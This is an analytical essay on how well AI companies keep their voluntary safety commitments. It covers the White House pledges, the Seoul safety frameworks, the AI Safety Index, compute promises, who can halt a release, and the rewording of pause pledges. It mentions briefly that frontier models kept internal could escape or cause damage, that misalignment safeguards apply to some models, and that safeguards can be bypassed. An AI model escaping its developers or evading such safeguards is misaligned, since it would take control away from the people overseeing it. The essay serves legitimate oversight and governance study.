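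Most of the difficulty in scoring a company's record comes from promises whose outcomes outsiders can't confirm. Suppose a company made ten promises, and outsiders can confirm that it kept four and broke one. It kept 40 percent of its promises if it broke the other five, and 90 percent if it kept them. Dropping the unknown cases gives 80 percent, but this assumes that the company kept the unconfirmed promises at the same rate as the confirmed ones, so it is better to report the range than a single figure.

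### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it.

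The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material that each company had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator using the same rubric, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments were so vague. The whole team then discussed the disagreements.

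The companies satisfied 256 of the 480 indicators, an average of 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

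Scores varied as much between promises as between companies. The averages ranged from 92 percent for marking AI-generated audio and images to 23 percent for protecting model weights. Public reporting averaged 64 percent, red-teaming 35 percent, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws 34 percent. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. None had a programme that met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand the technology.

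The figure for model weights is often given as 17 percent, as in Wang and colleagues' abstract, but their results section gives 22.9 percent. The difference comes entirely from the data-analysis firm Palantir. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, so they gave it full marks by default on all three security indicators. Giving it zero instead lowers the average to 16.7 percent, and leaving it out lowers it to 17.8 percent. Leaving it out is the best choice, because a promise that does not apply to a company cannot show whether the company keeps its promises. The score for marking audio and images has the same problem on a larger scale, since about half the companies did not make models that produce either. Without all these default passes, the overall average would be roughly 50 percent.

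Using the study to judge the 2026 accord means matching each commitment to the closest earlier promise. For the accord's external auditor, that is probably external red-teaming. Half of the 16 companies had evidence of it, including all five that later signed the accord. But the standard was low. Scale AI earned its point by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge, which is far less than an independent audit. For the accord's internal safety team, the closest promise is "empowering trust and safety teams". Of the five, only Google had shown that it did this. The base rate is therefore five out of five or one out of five, depending on the precedent, and anyone who quotes one should say which precedent they used.

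A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Some companies were presumably testing their models before they signed, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the earliest signatories scored well because the commitments suited their existing business. They did not compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed, whereas King and Lenox made that comparison for the chemical industry.

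### The deadline set in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy the model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

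Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, announced that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. A company with an incomplete framework would also fail this test, so the ten are not only companies that published nothing.

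By the end of 2025, there were more frameworks and more signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added organizations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, bringing the total to 20. Twelve had published a framework by late 2025 and eight had not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the more recent status of seven of them.

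| Signatories | Framework | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Published and since updated | June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Published | Late 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Not published | June 2026 |
| 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Not published | Late 2025 |

Some of the companies without a published framework may have a defence. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may have seen one that the public has not. The Seoul commitments also cover only frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, available in AGORA) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A company whose models were well behind could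 fairly argue that it had nothing to publish, though if it believed this, it could have said so before signing.

The record can therefore produce several fulfilment rates, all of them arithmetically correct.

| What counts as keeping the promise | Companies counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilling every part in public, February 2025 | 16 original signatories | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Publishing a framework by late 2025 | 16 original signatories | 10 of 16 (63%) |
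| Publishing a framework by late 2025 | All 20 signatories | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Publishing a framework by June 2026 | Signatories graded in the Index | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Publishing a framework by June 2026 | All companies graded in the Index | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The last two rows use the same five frameworks. The rate falls from 71 to 56 percent only because the last row includes Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed, so the 56 percent is not a fulfilment rate. The 71 percent is also misleading, because the institute mostly chose companies with leading models, which may be more likely to publish. Twelve of 20, or 60 percent, is the fairest figure for signatories in general, since it includes everyone who made the promise and allows for lateness. The 38 percent comes mainly from a stricter standard and an earlier date, so comparing it with the 60 percent would not show that companies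 had improved.

All six original signatories of the White House accord have published a framework, so they will probably announce a roadmap by 31 December.

But publishing a framework was the easiest part of the Seoul promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each one would have scored 54 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, although the signatories had promised in Seoul to set those thresholds.

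These scores concern documents, and a company can publish a good one without following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, though Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews. The number of published frameworks is also becoming less informative, because a California law, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish one. A company that does so for the first time in 2026 may be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise.

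### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of its Index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Unlike the two studies of promises and frameworks, the Index also includes tests of model behavior and reports of real harm. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall grade.

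Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ in the weakest area, existential safety, which means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI averaged 2.28 on a scale where a C+ begins at 2.3. The institute gives it a C in the table but a C+ in one place in the text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so a reader could easily mistake a difference of a few hundredths of a point for a real decline. Since that edition, the institute had also added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

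Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that everyone chose C or that half the panel chose B and half D. The reviewers' comments show some disagreement. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. There is a good case for letting experts use judgement, since a fixed formula might give a bug bounty as much weight as the power to stop a release. But their judgement would be easier to trust if the institute published the spread of grades.

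The institute is also an advocate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reflect this directly. One credits companies for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and the other credits them for answering the institute's own survey. Neither is itself a safety measure, although answering the survey gives outsiders more information.

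Shared concerns among reviewers probably lower every company's grade, so the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades. But a bias against one kind of company would affect the ranking too. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The complaint may have some merit for parts of the Index, but openness doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

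### Public statements as evidence

One of the institute's main findings is that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflicted with their commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The report also cites Meta, which had a whistleblowing policy that was reasonable on paper but was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. According to the report, between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models and weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

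The finding is believable, and it fits what Crilly and colleagues saw in other industries, where companies with nearly identical public commitments differed widely in what they did. But it is the reviewers' judgement, since the institute did not take a sample of statements and count how many came true. Some of the gap is also open to interpretation, because a company can care about safety and still oppose a bill it thinks is badly written. And whether a company openly drops a ban or secretly breaks it, the old statement is a poor guide to present conduct, but only the secret breach misleads people about what the company is doing now.

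If public statements are unreliable, so is much of the Index's evidence, which consists of what companies have published about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### What companies leave unpublished

All these scorecards favour companies that publish more about what they do. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a company's own material showed that it had acted, so a zero could mean that the company had done nothing or that it hadn't published what it did. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because nothing it published showed that they covered the risks named in the commitment. Adobe tested its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for a similar reason.

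Companies could earn points more easily through memberships and partnerships. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organizations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, which is consistent but generous.

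The problem is worst for security, since describing a defence in detail can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues gave companies a zero if they said nothing about protecting model weights, while the Future of Life Institute left the protection of weights out of its Index because companies so rarely disclose it. The zeros may be unfair to companies with good private security, though Wang and colleagues can fairly reply that at least one company had published evidence for each of their security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. Leaving the subject out means that a company could neglect one of the most important safeguards without lowering its score.

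The institute used its survey to look for work that companies had not publicized. The 35 questions covered subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and companies' internal use of models before release. Five of the nine companies answered. Meta and Google DeepMind shared details of whistleblowing arrangements that they had not published. The institute also asked about financial ties between companies and their outside evaluators, which matter for the reasons the Gujarat audits showed.

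But the companies write the answers, and nobody checks them. Anthropic answered that it had put most of its safety framework into operation, and the institute lists OpenAI's as still in progress. Anthropic may be further ahead, or OpenAI may describe itself more cautiously. Candour can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it admitted that the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess those risks earlier, but did not make that criticism of companies that had disclosed nothing. OpenAI deserves some credit for the admission.

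Agreement between the scorecards is less reassuring than it looks because they share sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead both the White House study and the Index, and Anthropic also has the highest-scoring framework. The researchers read many of the same public documents, and the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, which produced the framework scores. If one of these companies publishes excellent documents and ignores them, all three scorecards will overrate it.

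The best correction is to go back to the individual indicators and consider what a lack of public evidence implies for each. If a company promised to publish something and an outsider cannot find it after a proper search, the company has almost certainly broken the promise. But an outsider cannot tell from missing evidence whether a company did something it promised to do in private. The 64 percent average for public reporting in the White House study is therefore a fair estimate of how far companies kept that promise. The 23 percent for protecting model weights mainly measures how many of them had described their security, and the true figure for how far they kept the promise could be much higher.

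## Checking money, staff and the power to stop a release

Publishing a safety framework is easy for a company, which is one reason so many have done it. Promises that a company keeps in private are harder to assess, but they can show up in its budget, staffing and release dates. These are good evidence of commitment only if a company that merely wanted approval would have spent, hired or scheduled releases differently.

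### When a cost is informative

A costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome to imitate for an organization that doesn't intend to follow through. It separates substantive adopters from ceremonial ones only if ceremonial adopters would lose more than they gain by sending it, while substantive adopters would still benefit overall.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to a lab, and each week's delay to its next model costs it $10 million. The lab can earn that reputation by letting an outside panel hold the model back until the lab has fixed any serious faults. A lab that has been fixing faults all along expects to wait two weeks, which costs $20 million and leaves it $30 million ahead. A lab that has neglected them expects to wait eight weeks, at a cost of $80 million, and would lose $30 million by agreeing, so only the careful lab agrees.

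If the amounts change, the same act can stop showing which lab is careful. If a lab is about to sell shares and the reputation is worth $100 million, even a neglectful lab gains $20 million by agreeing, so both kinds of lab agree. If the reputation is still worth $50 million but each week of delay costs $30 million, even the careful lab would lose $10 million by agreeing, and its refusal would not indicate bad faith. Outsiders rarely know the real amounts, but they can ask what a company with no interest in safety would have lost by doing the same thing.

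*Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a looser definition. It counts any statement or act that will leave the sender worse off if the sender backs down or fails to deliver, and it distinguishes four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example | What can weaken the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Nobody notices the breach |
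| Sunk | At the start | A large investment in testing facilities | The sender is too rich to feel it |
| Instalment | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | The sender stops paying |
| Reducible | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Research into models that people can interpret more easily | The research would have paid for itself anyway |

CSET's case study of language models gave Anthropic as an example of instalment costs, because Anthropic had held back its first Claude model until another company released something similar. Most AI safety commitments only tie a company's hands, so the company loses nothing until somebody catches it breaking them.

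### OpenAI's promise of computing power

AI research needs large numbers of specialized chips, so a safety team's share of a lab's computing power, or compute, is a good measure of how much the lab prioritizes safety. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said the team had never received close to that share.

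According to these sources, the team got its compute from the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote after resigning that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five sources supported his account and said the problem had worsened after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would reflect worse on the pledge. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

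*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of later reporting, puts the team's actual allocation at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, often on the oldest hardware. The figure is plausible, but the summary doesn't make clear whether it is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later.

OpenAI could still argue that it has until July 2027 to keep its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that the promise covered AI safety over a multi-year period, which might let it count other teams' work.

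Waiting would also make the promise much easier to keep, because the 20 percent applies only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If its supply of compute grew at that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of the supply three years later.

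OpenAI may therefore not have broken the pledge as worded yet, but there is strong evidence that it didn't follow the pledge when budgeting while the team existed. If OpenAI had published a running total in the same units as the pledge, as US companies must do for share buybacks, outsiders could have seen the shortfall within months.

There is a reasonable case for disbanding a separate safety team. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. They might learn about problems sooner there, but outsiders would find it harder to check what resources they get. A former researcher quoted in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) said that nearly half the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024.

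### What Anthropic discloses about compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July.

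This estimate is more useful than a pledge because it describes what the company did and gives outsiders a figure to compare with later ones. But it covers a single week, and Anthropic both made it and decided what counted as safety work. Some of that work also improves the product, since customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't lie to them.

The 6 percent isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by a certain date. It also can't be converted to dollars using the nearly $10 billion that, according to You, Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, because that total isn't limited to research. The most useful next disclosure would be the same figure for a full year, calculated the same way, with the number of people doing the work. Much of the public information about safety staff comes from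 people who are leaving, so it is a poor guide to how many remain.

### Who can stop a release

A well-funded safety team can still be overruled on every release. An outsider should find out who can delay a release, who can overrule that person, and whether anyone has ever used the power to delay. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive could reject the safety group's advice, and the board could reverse that decision.

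Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders could overrule the trust if employees sided with them.

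Trustees who can replace directors have more power than an advisory committee, and research on buybacks suggests that a board's independence from its chief executive matters. But replacing directors is a slow way to stop the release of a particular model, since a lab could release it before the new board met. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

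Contracts that the public never sees can also contain vetoes. Tech Brew reports that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, championed a charter clause requiring the company to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely, and to help that rival instead. As Microsoft's 2019 investment closed, he discovered that Microsoft had a veto over any merger with such a rival. The account draws on Amodei's notes, and he now runs a competitor. If the account is right, anyone reading only OpenAI's charter would have badly overestimated the strength of the promise.

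The best evidence of authority is a delay that somebody imposed despite commercial pressure. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success) in August after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its framework. Some business customers reportedly lost access in the middle of tasks. That would be real commercial harm, but the report is thin and needs confirmation from OpenAI or the customers. An Anthropic spokesperson has also mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. A record that names the model, the planned date, the person who stopped the work and what changed before it resumed would be more useful than either example, because a safety delay is hard to tell from ordinary lateness without those details.

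### How ethics staff describe their work

Interviews with ethics staff at technology companies show how a team can do real work and still have little effect on the product. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, including four who worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Coworkers were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but often stopped being so when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former ethics worker said that "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

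Two other, less obvious obstacles were numerical targets and frequent reorganizations. Companies rewarded staff for meeting the targets, and it is hard to put a number on a harm that did not happen. Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they relied on relationships, which the reorganizations broke up. One intern had three bosses in three months. People who objected loudly also took a personal risk, and one left his company because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection.

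Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found much the same in 2023 interviews with 26 people at eight companies. The interviewees could measure problems much more easily than they could get them fixed. An applied scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." This company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so an outsider checking for those procedures would have found them.

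The interviews also include evidence against a purely cynical reading. Some companies had made ethics reviews compulsory and required essential changes to be made before release. Several interviewees thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. Ethics staff had the most success when they could present a problem as a matter of regulation or product quality, but many problems didn't fit either description.

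Both studies relied on people willing to talk. Many people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The interviewees mostly worked on problems such as fairness, and a team testing whether a model can help build a weapon may have more authority than they did. The studies are therefore good evidence of how decoupling works, but they do not show how common it is at today's leading AI labs.

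Some of this has since improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies described improvised work by individual enthusiasts, whereas those from 2023 onwards more often found dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and standard documentation. Even so, more than 120 of the papers reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. That total covers the whole period, so it can't show whether priorities have changed, but recent papers still report the problem. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which may make them better informed or more forgiving. Now that specialist roles are common, having them is weaker evidence of commitment than it was in 2019, and it is more useful to ask for an example of a product decision that the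 staff changed.

### Two expensive decisions by Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. It said the model's hacking ability had advanced too far for general release. This appeared costly, because Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else while rivals kept selling.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to restrict the model. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its abilities. If the company was short of chips, it might have served only a few large customers at first anyway, so the restriction would have lost it much less revenue than it seemed to. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid blame if a criminal used the model. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear gain in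 finding them. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the danger, but it may still have had these other motives.

The restriction was also short. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards on Mythos and its general-use counterpart, Fable, as it prepared to sell shares. Experience may have shown that the safeguards blocked too many harmless requests, or Anthropic may have given in to commercial pressure. Comparing the change with conditions Anthropic had set in advance would show which. The restricted release is at best moderate evidence of caution, because a company with little interest in safety might also have gained from it.

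Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence. The company lost its Pentagon work after refusing to lift limits on military use of its models, including in autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Voss reports that in August a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful.

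Self-interest could explain some of this too. The refusal may have helped Anthropic keep researchers who would have left over military work, or win customers who dislike it. Anthropic may also have expected to lose only one contract and been surprised by the designation, so the full damage may overstate how much it was willing to lose. But it kept refusing after the government had made refusal more damaging, when giving in would probably have ended the dispute. A company that had adopted the limits only to win approval would have had good reason to drop them at that point.

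The refusal makes Anthropic's promises about how customers may use its models more credible, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the company would stop developing a dangerous model. Anthropic had relaxed an earlier ban on military use, and Voss reports that it weakened its main safety policy around the time of the dispute.

### What staff dissent can show

Employees can see the budgets, test results and overruled objections that outsiders can't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge also feared that executives would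 put profits before safety.

Some dissenters have spoken under their own names. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, supported him. According to The State of AI, Anthropic's safeguards research lead, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February and written in a letter that "the world is in peril".

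Dissent is more credible when the dissenter risks a job or shares. This is especially true just before a stock market listing, when staff have most to lose, although critics also get more attention then. An anonymous source risks less than someone who resigns publicly, but may have no safe alternative. In 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested shares from former employees who criticized it. Silence under such terms is not evidence that staff are content. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it was changing the paperwork.

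Two dozen sources can't show what share of thousands of employees agree with them, especially since Mills did not say how many worked at either company. Fear of what executives might do doesn't show that the executives have broken a promise. The number of public dissenters is a poor way to rank companies, since Hubinger could support a critic openly while staff elsewhere may not dare to. Leike's complaint about compute was more useful than a general warning because it concerned a specific promise, and five other people supported it.

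The companies' replies to Mills were vaguer. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Mowshowitz had read the prospectus a month earlier and thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Companies have reason to stress restraint to reporters and growth to investors, so we can't be sure what Anthropic will do from either its reply or its prospectus.

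Mills also reported a debate about reserving future frontier models for the companies' own use. A veto over public releases would not cover those models, although they could still escape or cause damage inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders also need to know who can stop a model's training or internal use.

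## Watching what happens when a commitment starts to cost something

A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing a model that reaches a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Until a model comes near that threshold, a company that means to keep its pledge behaves much like one that doesn't, since both publish the pledge, run their tests and keep training.

When a model gets close to the threshold, the company can pause or build the safeguards in time. It can also decide that the model has not quite reached the threshold or that the rule was meant for a different kind of model, or it can rewrite or ignore the rule. Its choice is much better evidence of whether the commitment is substantive than years of compliance with a rule that required no sacrifice.

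### How to compare versions

Rewriting a rule usually leaves the clearest public record. A reader can save a dated copy of every version of a company's framework, including the footnotes, and compare each version with the previous one clause by clause. A change is stricter if the company must now do something it could have skipped before, looser if it may now do something the old text ruled out, and clearer if the duty is the same but a breach would be easier to recognize. The reader can then note what the company had recently published about how close its models were to the threshold.

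Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, is the easiest to check because Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website and provides marked-up comparisons for several of them. It lists no comparison for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite.

| Version | Main changes | Mark | How close were the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Introduced the pause pledge | First version | Models were mostly chatbots |
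| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the pledge, added a threshold for AI research, allowed more time between tests | Stricter and looser | Anthropic was still preparing its next level of safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold, dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Stricter and looser | As above |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard | Looser | Anthropic activated the standard that month |
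| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional pause pledge, added regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Defined that threshold more exactly, gave Anthropic's trust a say over outside reviews | Clearer, then stricter | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview that month |

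The company's summary is useful for finding changes, but not for judging how much they matter. Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision", yet it narrowed the security standard in the same month that the standard began to apply. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that a trick for bypassing its safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is respectable, but the timing is what one would expect if the company had found the old standard too hard to meet.

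In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of improving the tests. The disclosure suggests that the company was concerned with more than appearances, since it could have kept quiet about such a short delay.

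### The old pause terms and the new ones

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures, in a passage PC Gamer quoted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as covering both development and deployment. In October 2024 Anthropic still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Neither wording made the pledge conditional on what other companies did.

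Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the duty to delay depend on competitors. This duty applies only to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

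Suppose instead that Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so neither promise requires a delay. With several strong labs competing, this is probably the most likely situation, and pausing alone would be expensive.

Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about a model. The board and the company's trust must also approve the risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors.

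Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a model had become "highly capable". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public still can't check the capability on which the remaining promises depend.

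### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals before Anthropic did, through an exception added to its framework in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The finding is a good reason to compare the versions of each company's pledge, but it doesn't show how much each one changed, because "weakened or voided" covers anything from an added condition to a deleted promise.

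Some of these companies tightened other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the company's internal use of models. The institute welcomed this but asked the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. The institute also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks and added provisions on losing control of a model. Counting stricter and looser changes would therefore mislead, because a company can add ten reporting duties while removing the one clause that might have stopped a model.

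A company may also avoid a burdensome rule without changing its wording. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives several examples collected by the watchdog group The Midas Project. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Under that reading, the duty depended on an ability OpenAI had no robust way of measuring.

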